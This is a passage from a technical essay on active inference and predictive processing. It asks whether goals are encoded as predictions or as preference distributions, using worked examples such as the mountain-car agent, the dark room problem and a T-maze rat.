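If the predicted arm angle is 60 degrees and the sensed angle is 0, a precision of 9 for the prediction and 1 for the signal gives an estimate of 54 degrees. The reflexes then lift the arm to 54 degrees, which removes the difference between the estimate and the signal from the muscles. With precisions of 1 and 9, the estimate is 6 degrees, so the reflexes barely move the arm.

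Whether the arm reaches 60 degrees also depends on what happens to the prediction after the first comparison. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the estimate becomes the next prediction, so the arm stops at 54 degrees with the strong prediction and at 6 with the weak one. If the system instead keeps predicting 60 and repeats the comparison, the arm approaches 60 in both cases. With the strong prediction it reaches 59.4 degrees on the second round. With the weak one it reaches 11.4 on the second round and about 39 after ten, provided that nothing such as gravity opposes these small steps. Precision therefore determines how strongly a prediction acts on the body. Whether the prediction acts as a goal also depends on whether it persists after the comparison, and high precision is only one way to help it persist.

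### A car that has only been carried uphill

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tried the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

The researchers first chose a "desired" distribution of positions and speeds, centred on a car at rest in the parking spot. They then added forces to the landscape and tuned them until a car left to itself would end up there. In 16 trials with the engine disabled, they pushed the car at random and let the forces bring it back while the agent sensed the car's motion. From this, the agent correctly learned that cars in this world get carried to the parking spot.

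The test removed the helpful forces, enabled the engine and turned learning off. The agent still expected to be carried. When it sensed that it wasn't, its engine made up the difference, so the car backed up the far slope and then climbed to the goal. The engine also cancelled the push of an unexpected wind. In another demonstration, the agent's model described motion along a looping, chaotic path, and the agent drove itself along that path in a world where everything comes to rest.

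Friston and colleagues conclude that they didn't need the notion of reward, value or utility, and the agent indeed had none. But they chose a target and built a world around it, so the agent got its goal through experience, where a reinforcement learner would have got it through a reward function. The agent's belief about the landscape was false throughout the test, and because learning was turned off, the simulation doesn't show whether that belief would have survived. The agent would have seen little to contradict it while the engine kept the car on the expected path, but a failed climb would have been evidence against it.

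Precision, the weight given to the agent's expectations, also played a role usually attributed to desire. As the researchers lowered it, the car first rocked back and forth more than it needed to, then dithered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stayed there, even though its expectations about the route had not changed. Friston and colleagues suggest that dopamine may encode this precision, which would explain why people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, have trouble starting movements.

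The agent's model contained no actions, however, so the agent couldn't compare one course of action with another. In the two-option choice, suppose an agent firmly predicts that it will receive 4. It can notice an error after choosing, but it can't work out from the prediction alone which option to take. It would have to look ahead and also decide how to count errors. If it minimises the average squared error, it will choose the safe option, which has an error of 1 against 8 for the gamble. If it cares only about matching the prediction exactly, it will choose the gamble, which succeeds half the time, while the safe option never does. The prediction of 4 doesn't specify how bad each miss is, which is a question of value.

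### Why the predictions have to be false

On this theory, an agent has to be wrong about its own body in order to move, for example by registering its arm at 54 degrees when it hangs at 0. Wiese (2017) argues from this feature of the theory in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*. To start a movement, the brain must turn down the sensory errors that signal a body at rest, because otherwise they would correct the prediction before the muscles could fulfil it. The review *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* similarly describes the mechanism as setting a desired outcome and suppressing updates to the prediction of it.

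Junker and colleagues also apply Wiese's phrase to beliefs about the environment. An animal that acts on expectations of food and warmth must keep expecting them in a cold place with nothing to eat. Daniel Yon and his co-authors called such expectations "stubborn" in 2019 because they resist evidence that would normally change them. The error about food has to last as long as the famine, much longer than the momentary error about the arm.

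One could object that the agent misrepresents nothing. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* calls the proprioceptive prediction a "set point" for the reflexes, and setting a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room at 16 isn't a mistake about the room. But a set point isn't a belief about the present temperature, so the comparison removes the error only by giving up the original claim. The comparison is also not quite accurate, because a thermostat's setting doesn't change its reading, whereas the prediction of 60 degrees pulls the estimate of the arm's position up from 0 to 54.

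### The dark room

If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, it is hard to see why anyone leaves a dark, quiet room, where there is almost nothing to mispredict. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) sets out this difficulty and the usual answers to it. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of related worries. At least two need separating, namely whether the theory gives an agent any reason to leave and whether that reason explains anything.

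Hunger is the obvious reason to leave a dark room. In their 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues accept that reducing surprise can mean staying in the dark, which they call "a nice description of going to bed", but add that the agent will sooner or later meet surprising states such as dehydration. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, replies that someone lying in the dark can predict her growing hunger very well, and can starve to death without being surprised. This leaves unexplained why an accurate prediction of hunger should move her to eat.

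Friston, Thornton and Clark took up the problem in 2012, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the reply that supporters of active inference usually make. The objection confuses two quantities. One is the variety of an agent's input, which is indeed lowest in the dark. The other is surprise relative to the agent's model,

surprise = −ln p(observation | model)

which may be high there. Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any waking moment and light 99%. Unbroken darkness has no variety at all, but each moment of it has a surprise of 4.6, against 0.01 for light. Other animals have other models, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

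This gives the agent a reason to leave, as Sun and Firestone accept, but it works only if the model doesn't change. A person who learned from her surroundings would come to expect darkness after enough of it, and her surprise would fall without her moving. So the prediction "I don't stay in dark rooms" must also resist being changed by experience.

Sun and Firestone mainly object that such an explanation is too easy to give. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which explained behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that reinforcement then explained nothing, because one could say the same of any behaviour. Explaining a gift to charity by a prediction that one will do good deeds seems open to the same objection.

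Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that explaining action by desires is just as circular, as in "we give because we want to act charitably". They say some stubborn predictions are innate, such as the expectation of normal blood sugar, which persists through a famine. Others are habits, which gain precision through repetition, or are learned from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim the theory is testable because, given an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from reducing prediction error over the long term.

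The claim is fair, but it depends on identifying the initial expectations without looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Physiologists can do this for blood sugar by measuring the range that the body defends. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for charity except by watching who gives. The theory therefore seems to have the most empirical content for bodily goals, and the least for behaviour like charity, which made the dark room a problem for a theory of the whole mind.

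Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that tries to reduce its errors over a long future has reason to learn about the world now, even if exploring surprises it for a while. Formally, such an agent minimises *expected* free energy, a score for future courses of action that includes the information the agent expects to gain. They concede that this may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters.

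In a second paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone ask how far ahead an agent is supposed to look, since a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would give different predictions. They also mention people who replay a favourite song they have little left to learn from, and terminally ill patients who finally take the trip they always wanted. Curiosity probably gets many agents out of the dark room, but it doesn't account for much of what they do outside it. Seth and colleagues have also changed the theory, because an agent that scores possible futures does more than fulfil its current predictions.

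### Optimism and pessimism

In the same paper, Sun and Firestone replace the dark room with a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies the right balance of salts and a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal. Every bodily prediction comes true there, yet most people would still want to leave. Supporters can add predictions about friends and mountain walks, but Sun and Firestone object that the list then follows the person's desires. They argue that calling a prediction optimistic already presupposes a desire, since an ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day alone in meditation, which is what the ascetic wants.

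A supporter could drop the word "optimistic" and say only that some predictions have high precision, for the reasons Van de Cruys and colleagues give. This avoids defining the theory in terms of desire, but it doesn't answer Sun and Firestone's better example, which concerns people who predict something they hope to prevent. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If people act to fulfil their predictions, she should drink more, and her friends, who expect the same, should encourage her. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash don't try to cause one.

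Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this by claiming that precise *proprioceptive* predictions have a special role in moving the body. The forecast of a drunken evening is a thought about how things will go, and it needn't produce any prediction about where her hand will be. This seems the right reply for a supporter, but it creates a problem for the idea of precision. Suppose she has drunk too much on each of the last fifty such evenings. By any statistical standard her forecast is precise, and the expectation of going home sober, which has to guide her if she succeeds, is not. The precision that moves people therefore differs from the precision that measures reliability. It has to be assigned on some other basis, one that separates the futures she wants from those she merely expects.

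### The contaminated water

Klein's chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) argues the point with a dilemma about learning, which Junker and colleagues lay out in some detail. Suppose a person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence could revise that prediction, the easiest way to remove the error would be to stop expecting to drink, and thirst would never lead to drinking. So the prediction must resist revision. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should not drink it, so the prediction must change.

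One response is to add an exception, so that she predicts drinking unless the water is unsafe. She would also need exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and situations that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, so Sun and Firestone ask how the exceptions could get into a prediction that nothing can revise. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't add them. If it could revise the prediction, a long spell of thirst without water would also count as evidence that she doesn't drink when thirsty, and the prediction would weaken when she most needed it.

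In Klein's Humean alternative, the thirsty person's beliefs follow the evidence and her desires change, so that she now prefers bottled drinks to tap water. He draws on David Lewis's view that any desires can go with any beliefs. As in the antibiotic case, a Humean could give an even simpler explanation, that she still wants to quench her thirst and stay well, and only her belief about the water has changed.

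The predictive account can imitate the Humean distinction between basic and instrumental desires. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the generative model, from which the brain derives its predictions, itself includes expectations about when to act and when to update. One might then suppose a deep prediction of staying healthy, which resists revision, and beneath it a revisable prediction that drinking this water will help. Learning that the water is contaminated would revise only the second. This escapes the immediate dilemma, but the deep prediction now plays the role of the Humean's basic desire, and the shallow one depends on it as a desire for the means depends on a desire for the end. The hunger striker is a harder case because even the deep prediction has to yield, and saying that ideology gained precision describes that change without predicting it.

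In the 2018 paper, Klein concludes more generally that solutions within predictive coding either fail to match behaviour or require too much computation. The simple prediction about drinking doesn't match behaviour, and adding all its exceptions seems likely to require too much computation.

### One state for two jobs

The philosopher Andy Clark defended the opposite view in 2020, arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs. On his account, as Junker and colleagues report it, a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. An agent that wants a glass of water predicts that it is already drinking one, which produces a prediction error that it removes by acting. Such predictions vary in form and timescale, and their relative precision determines which ones lead to action.

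The view is attractive because it explains perception and action by the same process, and because it suggests why wanting and expecting affect each other as much as they do. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention placebos, where a confident expectation of relief reduces pain and changes activity as far down as the spinal cord. They conclude that there is "no essential difference" between goals and beliefs, and that the direction of fit of any given state is a constant negotiation. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't that good, and lowers her expectation, so that something like a goal becomes something like a belief. But the child may well be disappointed, and it is hard to see why she would be if her goal had simply turned into an accurate belief. It seems more natural to say that she changed her mind about her ability while still wishing it were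 greater.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence. If someone holds the arm from the earlier example at 20 degrees, with a precision of 9 on the prediction and 1 on the evidence, the estimate is 56 degrees. An agent with only this state has nearly lost track of where its arm is, although it needs that information to push in the right direction. When something unexpectedly disturbs people's reach, they adjust at once, so they evidently register where the hand is as well as where it should go. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty and adds that people correct their movements as they make them.

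This seems to be the strongest objection to the beliefs-only view, because it concerns the ordinary control of movement, which the theory was supposed to explain best. A supporter could reply that the brain has many levels, and one may predict the arm's goal while another tracks its position. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but hold that at least one does. But if different levels hold the goal and the position, then the brain uses separate states for the two, which is roughly what Humeans maintain.

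Yon and colleagues also use clinical evidence to argue for keeping belief and desire apart, but this evidence is weaker. People with drug addictions may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe are useless. But Yon and colleagues describe the first case as a split between expectations about pleasure and expectations about one's own future actions, which Clark can accept as a split between two predictions. The cases show that the brain needs more than one prediction, which he doesn't deny.

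In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) defend the predictive account of desire by giving some predictions, which they call "first priors", priority over others. They argue that people use first priors to make sense of situations through feeling. This priority probably makes the account truer to human motivation, but it also brings back some of the structure that Clark wanted to remove.

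### The four questions

The goal is part of the agent's predictions. In the mountain car example, it is encoded in the learned equations of motion, in the same parameters that describe how the hills push the car. Friston and colleagues wrote down a target distribution, but they used it only to build the training world and never gave it to the agent.

In principle, evidence about the world can revise the goal, so the theory needs a way to prevent this while the agent acts. In the simulation, the researchers turned learning off. In the general account, precision keeps the goal fixed, but critics doubt that it can do so when the agent is thirsty and still let the goal change when the water is contaminated.

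Whether you can change the goal without changing anything else depends on the level. At the spinal cord, you can easily replace a predicted angle of 60 degrees with 30. To give the car a new parking spot, Friston and colleagues would expose it to a new environment, which would also change its beliefs about how the landscape moves it.

The goal distorts predictions by design. The estimate of 54 degrees for an arm hanging at 0 starts the movement. In control as inference, Levine could remove the equivalent distortion, which improved the agent's choices. Here, removing it would give the agent an exact estimate of its arm's position but no reason to lift the arm.

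## Expected free energy: preferences written as a probability distribution over outcomes

The agent in the mountain-car experiment could not compare two courses of action, because its model contained no actions. In 2015 Friston and colleagues published a version of active inference in which the agent predicts what it would observe under each plan and scores the plan by its *expected free energy*. A plan scores well if it leads to observations that the agent prefers or can learn from. Junker and colleagues call this "preference" predictive processing and regard it as a different theory from the "optimistic" one, in which the goal is one of the agent's predictions. In the preference theory the agent compares its predictions with a goal, although Friston and colleagues still write the goal as a probability distribution and call it a prior belief.

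### How the agent chooses

The world is in some hidden state, which the agent can't see directly, and each state produces observations, also called outcomes. Three tables of numbers, or matrices, make up the core of the agent's model:

- A gives the probability of each outcome in each state, P(o | s).
- B gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action, P(s′ | s, a).
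- C gives the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, P(o | C).

A and B together make up the world model. C has the mathematical form of a forecast but need not be accurate. If the agent strongly prefers food to an empty dish, C gives food a high probability even where food is scarce.

A policy here is usually a fixed sequence of actions. For each policy π, the agent uses B to work out which states it would probably reach, Q(s | π), and A to work out what it would probably see there, Q(o | π). From these it calculates the expected free energy G(π), and it then picks policies with probability

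p(π) ∝ p₀(π) × exp(−γ G(π))

The prior p₀ can represent habit. The *policy precision* γ sets how consistently the agent picks the policy with the lowest score. At γ = 0 the agent acts on habit alone, and at very high γ it almost always takes the best policy.

### Two ways to write the score

The definition of G averages over the states and outcomes that the agent predicts under π:

G(π) = E[ ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

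Here P̃ is a "biased" model in which outcomes occur as often as the agent prefers them. The usual choice is P̃(o, s) = P(o | C) × Q(s | o, π), so that the states are whatever the preferred outcomes would indicate. Substituting this into the definition gives

G(π) = −E[ ln P(o | C) ] − E[ KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

The first average is the policy's *value*, the log preference the agent expects for its observations. The second is its *information gain*, how much the agent expects an observation to shift its beliefs about the hidden state. Both enter G with a minus sign, so a low G means high value, high information gain or some of each.

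Information gain is symmetric. An observation reduces uncertainty about the state by exactly as much, on average, as knowing the state would reduce uncertainty about the observation. The information gain therefore equals H(Q(o | π)) − E[ H(P(o | s)) ], where H is entropy, and putting this into the formula gives a second version:

G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C) ) + E[ H(P(o | s)) ]

The KL divergence is the *risk*, which measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from the outcomes it prefers. The other term is the *ambiguity*, the average noisiness of the observations in the states it would visit. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives both forms and a proof that they are equal.

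### A rat and a cue

Friston and colleagues demonstrated the agent with a simulated rat in a T-maze. The rat starts at the centre, food is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. To see how the two forms work, suppose the cue is never wrong and the rat gets food 90% of the time in the arm that has it and 10% in the other. The rat's log preferences, up to a constant, are 2 for food, −2 for an empty arm and 0 for anything else. Its possible first moves then score as follows.

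| First move | Value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | −2.35 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Go to the cue | −2.35 | 0.69 | 1.66 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Try either arm | −2.35 | 0.37 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 1.99 |

All the moves have the same value, because a blind choice of arm is as likely to lead to a bad outcome as a good one. The cue settles a 50:50 question, so it provides ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). The rat also learns something by trying an arm, but less, because even the right arm is sometimes empty. In the other form of the score, the same difference appears as ambiguity.

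At a precision of 1 and with no habits, the rat goes to the cue 34% of the time and to each arm about 25% of the time. At a precision of 10, it goes to the cue 93% of the time. Once it has seen the cue, it knows where the food is and chooses based on value. Between the two arms, it chooses the one the cue indicates 96% of the time, even at a precision of 1.

Even without a bonus for information, a planner that cared only about food would visit the cue if it looked two moves ahead and took into account that it could choose its arm after seeing the cue. The standard active inference agent doesn't plan this way, because its policies are fixed sequences such as "cue, then left". It recalculates after each observation, so it does act on what the cue shows, but it can't take that into account when deciding whether to visit, and the information bonus makes up for this.

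The bonus is only a rough substitute. It is 0.69 for any cue that settles a question with two equally likely answers about a state in the model, so a cue about which way the experimenter is facing would attract the rat as strongly as a cue about the food. It also stays at 0.69 however much the food matters, whereas information is more useful to a planner when the stakes are higher.

### The gamble again

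In the two-option choice, the agent prefers outcomes in proportion to exp(reward). The weights are e³, e⁴ and e⁰, which give C probabilities of 0.27 for the payoff of 3, 0.72 for 4 and 0.01 for 0. Assume no ambiguity, no habits and a precision of 1. The safe option yields 3 for certain, so its risk is −ln 0.265 = 1.33. The gamble's risk is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.721) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.0132) = 1.63

and the agent picks the safe option 58% of the time. It doesn't make the mistake of plain conditioning on success, since it gives the coin its true odds. Yet it gambles 42% of the time, and the fixed-dynamics version of control as inference gambled only 27% of the time with the same payoffs.

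The difference comes from the entropy inside the KL divergence. Rosas and colleagues point out that when preferences are proportional to exp(reward), an expected reward is the same thing, up to a constant, as an expected log preference. It follows that

risk = constant − expected reward − entropy of the predicted outcomes

The gamble thus scores 2.69, its average payoff of 2 plus 0.69 for being unpredictable, which is less than the safe option's 3. If it paid 4 or 1 instead of 4 or 0, it would score 3.19 and the agent would usually take it, although it would still pay less on average than the safe option. The agent isn't trying to maximize its payoff, because risk reaches its minimum of zero only when a plan's outcomes match C exactly. It would therefore turn down a certain 4 for a lottery that pays 4 with probability 0.72, 3 with probability 0.27 and 0 otherwise, which averages 3.68.

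Writing preferences as a distribution is defensible for the biological quantities that the theory was built for. An animal has a range of healthy temperatures and a varied diet, which a distribution describes better than a single best value. The approach is hard to defend for money or points.

The result also depends on how the modeller represents the coin flip. The calculation above treats the fall of the coin as a hidden state that the payoff reveals, so the extra 0.69 is information gain. The agent gets credit for finding out how the coin landed, although that knowledge is useless afterwards. If the modeller instead describes the same gamble as leading to a single state that produces a payoff of 4 or 0 at random, the randomness moves from B to A and counts as ambiguity of 0.69. This cancels the information gain, and the agent picks the safe option 73% of the time.

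### When it maximises reward

The entropy of the outcomes can't exceed the logarithm of their number, while rewards have no upper limit. If all the payoffs are multiplied by 10, the safe option scores 30 and the gamble 20.69, and the agent is almost certain to take the safe option. If they are divided by 10, the scores are 0.3 and 0.89, and the agent gambles 64% of the time. With sharp preferences, expected free energy ranks one-step choices by average reward and uses information and variety only to break ties.

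Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues proved in 2023 that the standard scheme can choose reward-maximising actions when it plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. This is because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions, which leave out how the agent would react to what it sees along the way. They also showed that a recursive version, in which the agent considers what it would do after each possible observation, can maximise reward over any finite horizon.

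### Preferences as priors, success as evidence

Control as inference conditions on success, whereas active inference writes the preferences into the model as a prior over observations. In their comparison of the two frameworks, Millidge and colleagues trace the differences in behaviour to this choice. Put both in a world with hidden states, let reward depend on what the agent observes, and the scores to minimise are

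control as inference: −expected reward + ambiguity

active inference: −expected reward + ambiguity − entropy of predicted outcomes

Millidge and colleagues describe the ambiguity term as absent from active inference, but it is absent only from the value-plus-information form, where the information gain already includes it. Control as inference and active inference actually differ in the entropy term. In the T-maze, a control-as-inference agent would avoid the noisy arms but would be indifferent between visiting the cue and standing still, since both are unambiguous and neither yields food. It explores only through random choice, whereas the active inference agent goes where it expects to learn.

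Millidge and colleagues also argue that active inference loses a degree of freedom as a result. Control as inference has one distribution for what a state looks like and another for how good it is. They construct a variant of active inference that puts the preferences in the likelihood, the table relating states to observations. That table then has to describe both a state's appearance and its value, so the agent can't represent the two independently. More generally, they say that active inference "contaminates" an accurate model with values and so biases perception.

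This criticism applies to their variant and to the mountain-car agent, but it mostly doesn't apply to the agent with three matrices. That agent predicts outcomes with A and B, which contain no preferences, and uses C only to score the predictions. The biased model P̃ appears in the derivation, but the agent doesn't use it to infer what is true.

Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, argue that the two frameworks don't differ in any deep way. On their account, active inference is control as inference with hidden states and a cost placed on observations. They use a single inference procedure on a sequence of "measurements", in which the entries up to the present are real data and the later ones are the values the designer wants. The procedure estimates the state from the real entries and finds controls that would produce the desired ones. On a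 linear system with Gaussian noise, it reproduces the classic optimal controller. This is a favourable case for their claim, because the controls in such systems don't affect how much the agent learns, so the information gain is the same for every plan. The frameworks do differ in the T-maze, where some plans give the agent more information than others.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Supporters of active inference regard the information term as one of the theory's main attractions. Reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for exploration by hand, whereas here curiosity seems to follow from the same principle as perception. Perception, according to the theory, minimises *variational free energy*,

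F = E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln p(o, s) ]

which is an upper bound on surprise, −ln p(o). The usual argument says that an agent whose nature is to minimise free energy must expect to go on minimising it, and because it doesn't know its future observations, it has to minimise the expected amount.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the premise and dispute the last step. If one simply carries F into the future, the result is

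E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

which they call the free energy of the future. Expected free energy has Q(s | π), the agent's belief before the observation, where this formula has Q(s | o), its belief afterwards. The substitution looks minor, but it amounts to subtracting the information gain. The free energy of the future contains no reward for learning, and Millidge and colleagues show that it can even penalise learning, in the same way that F penalises beliefs for straying from the prior. (The penalty arises when the preferences are in the likelihood. With the preferences in C, the information terms cancel and the agent is indifferent to learning.) They add that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, so minimising it pushes surprise down. Expected free energy is a lower bound if the agent's inferences are accurate, and minimising a lower bound guarantees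 nothing about the quantity above it.

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) justifies expected free energy differently, deriving it as an upper bound on the surprise of future states in systems that tend towards a steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument starts from another quantity, a Gibbs free energy, and that one must then explain why an agent should minimise that quantity.

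Millidge and colleagues' own proposal is to bring the agent's predictions close to its desires by minimising the KL divergence between an accurate model and a biased copy of it, over states and outcomes together. This objective contains the same information gain, and it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has the observation, so one formula could serve for both perception and planning. However, with preferences in C, the objective reduces to the risk alone, and in the T-maze the reliable cue and the noisy arm tie at 1.66. Millidge and colleagues present the extra attraction to unpredictable outcomes as another reason to explore, but an agent explores poorly if it can't tell a good source of information from a poor one.

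The dispute weakens the claim that an agent needs only beliefs and a drive to reduce surprise, though it doesn't show that expected free energy is a bad objective. If curiosity doesn't follow from the drive to reduce surprise, the modeller has chosen to make the agent value information, much as they chose C.

### Corrections and grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues start from ordinary inference in a model that includes the preferences and show which entropy terms turn it into planning with expected free energy. One is the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which stops the agent from valuing randomness in its own actions. Another subtracts the entropy of the next state given the action, which is the bonus the gamble received for its spread of outcomes. The remaining terms concern observations. They penalise ambiguity and reward *novelty*, the information an observation would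 give about fixed but unknown features of the world, such as the layout of a maze.

Nuijten and colleagues tested these terms on three small grid worlds, over 1,000 episodes each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross ice with holes in it and can use one step to switch its sensors permanently to a precise mode. The full method succeeded in 96% of episodes, while the methods without observation terms succeeded in 50% to 55%. Their earlier algorithm, which handled ambiguity but not novelty, did as well as the full method.

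In RockSample, the agent can collect rocks that are good or bad, check a rock from a distance, or leave for a reward of 1. A check gives one noisy reading and changes nothing else. Only the full method checked any rocks. It collected 98.7% of the good rocks for an average reward of 4.01, while all the other methods went straight to the exit. In Wumpus World, where the agent must infer the positions of hidden dangers from local signs, the full method succeeded 40.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the earlier algorithm and 5.5% for planning for reward alone. Adding only the bonus for spread raised success to 24.0%, probably because the agent sometimes slips, which makes the results of its moves uncertain.

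These results show that the novelty term helps in this family of algorithms. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent should value information for its own sake, because all the methods hold the agent's beliefs about the layout fixed while it plans. A planner that maximizes only reward therefore can't foresee that checking a rock would change its beliefs about that rock. A planner that did foresee this would check rocks in order to collect more reward, as a food-seeking rat with enough foresight would visit the cue. Nuijten and colleagues did not include such a planner among their five methods. It would need much more computation, which is a practical argument for the novelty term.

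### The case for calling C a desire

Junker and colleagues argue that C meets both of their criteria for a desire, because the agent uses C to choose policies and can learn about its environment without changing C. They also note that a standard machine-learning textbook describes decision models of this type as hidden Markov models (models of a changing hidden state) with added nodes for actions and rewards. Active inference has the same structure, with C in place of the rewards.

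Their agent that prefers red in a blue world shows how the two kinds of state can differ. Suppose C gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1, and the agent has learned that everything it can reach is blue. Every policy then has a risk of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, so the preference favours no policy over any other and doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. Now suppose a door opens to a room where the agent expects to see red one time in five. Going through has a risk of 1.36, and at a precision of 1 the agent does so 72% of the time. C has not changed, and the agent never came to believe that its old surroundings were red. A Humean would say that a standing desire began to motivate the agent once it had a belief about how to satisfy it. However, about half of the door's advantage comes from the bonus for varied outcomes, and an agent with no colour preference would go through 62% of the time.

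In *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022), Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish active inference models of motor control, which don't require desires, from models of decision-making, which have mathematical terms corresponding to what an agent desires and how strongly. They argue that the word "desire" is missing from the equations because of the level of description.

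The preference theory also deals more easily with ties. Junker and colleagues raise the old case of a donkey midway between two equal bales of hay. If the donkey has only predictions, and its predictions of eating from each bale are equally precise, it is hard to see what would make it favour one. An agent with preferences gives the two policies the same score and picks one at random.

C is still an unusual desire because it concerns observations. An agent that wants to see red would be satisfied by red spectacles. The woman with the infection wants to be free of it, and a faulty test that came back negative would not give her that. This is fairly easy to fix, because a modeller can place the preferences on hidden states instead, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) points out. The agent would then want the world to be a certain way and would treat observations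 as evidence about it.

C doesn't contain everything that motivates the agent. An agent with flat preferences, for which no outcome is better than any other, will still act to reduce its uncertainty. If only desires motivate, as Humeans hold, the agent must also have a desire for information, which is built into the formula for G rather than into any of the model's matrices. This is compatible with the Humean view if desires are understood broadly as pro-attitudes, since a fixed disposition to seek information then counts as one.

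### The case for calling it a belief

Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view in the theory's 2022 textbook. They write that an agent's preference for one plan over another is "simply a belief about what it expects to do" (quoted by Junker and colleagues), and they acknowledge that this will seem strange to anyone used to separating value from belief.

The distribution p(π) is plainly an accurate forecast of the agent's own behaviour, since an agent that gives the safe option a probability of 58% will take it 58% of the time. But the agent derives this forecast from G, which depends on C, and that leaves open whether C is itself a forecast.

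In the blue world, C would be a very bad prediction. The agent's matrices A and B imply that it will see blue with certainty, while C gives red a probability of 0.9. If both were beliefs about what the agent will see, it would hold two incompatible beliefs and do nothing to reconcile them. Reading C as a belief about what creatures of this kind normally encounter removes the contradiction, because such a belief could be true of the species and false of this individual. But that reading doesn't explain why the agent acts to make itself typical, since many people know what is usual for their age and have no wish to conform.

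Suppose first that C is an ordinary forecast, so that the preferred distribution for each policy is the one the agent predicts under that policy. Every policy then has zero risk, and policies differ only in ambiguity. The rat would not care whether it found food and would have no reason to leave the centre.

Suppose instead that C is the agent's overall forecast, averaged over what it might do. In the two-option choice, an agent that expects to gamble with probability g forecasts a 3 with probability 1 − g, and a 4 and a 0 with probability g/2 each. The risks are then

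safe option: −ln(1 − g)

gamble: −ln g

At a precision of 1 and with no other habits, the agent gambles with probability exactly g, the probability it already expected, whatever the payoffs. An agent that expected to gamble 80% of the time would still gamble 80% of the time if the prize rose from 4 to 400 or fell to nothing. C can change what the agent does only if it differs from what the agent already expects.

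Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot have both parsimony and scope. A version in which the mind contains only predictions struggles to explain planning and choice, while a version that explains them with preferences includes something that works as a desire. Parr and colleagues could still say that probability distributions describe both predictions and preferences. This is true, and it lets a modeller apply the same methods to both, but it is a weaker claim than that desires are beliefs.

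### The four questions

The matrix C encodes the goal, separately from the world model in A and B. The agent's interest in information comes from the formula for G, and the policy prior can add habits that serve neither the goal nor information gathering.

In the standard scheme, the agent updates A and B from what it observes, but this evidence doesn't change its preferences, C. Few models include an update rule for C. In those that do, the agent learns its preferences from experience.

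An engineer can change the goal by replacing C. If the reward for the safe payoff fell from 3 to 1, the agent would gamble 84% of the time, and the coin in its world model would still be fair. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mountain car controller that has a model of the car's physics and a separate factor for the preferred future observations. Changing where the car should park would require changing only that factor. In the 2009 mountain car agent, the goal was part of the agent's beliefs about how the hills push the car.

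Preferences don't distort the predictions of the agent with three matrices. It gives the gamble a 50% chance of paying 4 however much it wants a 4, because it calculates Q(o | π) from A and B, and the biased model affects only the score. But modellers choose to build the agent this way, and the separation doesn't follow from the principle that perception and action minimise one quantity. In their paper on the origin of the objective, Millidge and colleagues ask how an agent with only a biased model could make the accurate predictions that planning needs, and they answer by giving it an accurate model as well.

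## Preferences learned by counting what the agent sees

A few active inference models let the agent learn its preference distribution, C. One of them learns preferences by the same rule as facts, so its goal behaves like an ordinary belief, and the model shows how evidence affects such a goal.

### The counting rule

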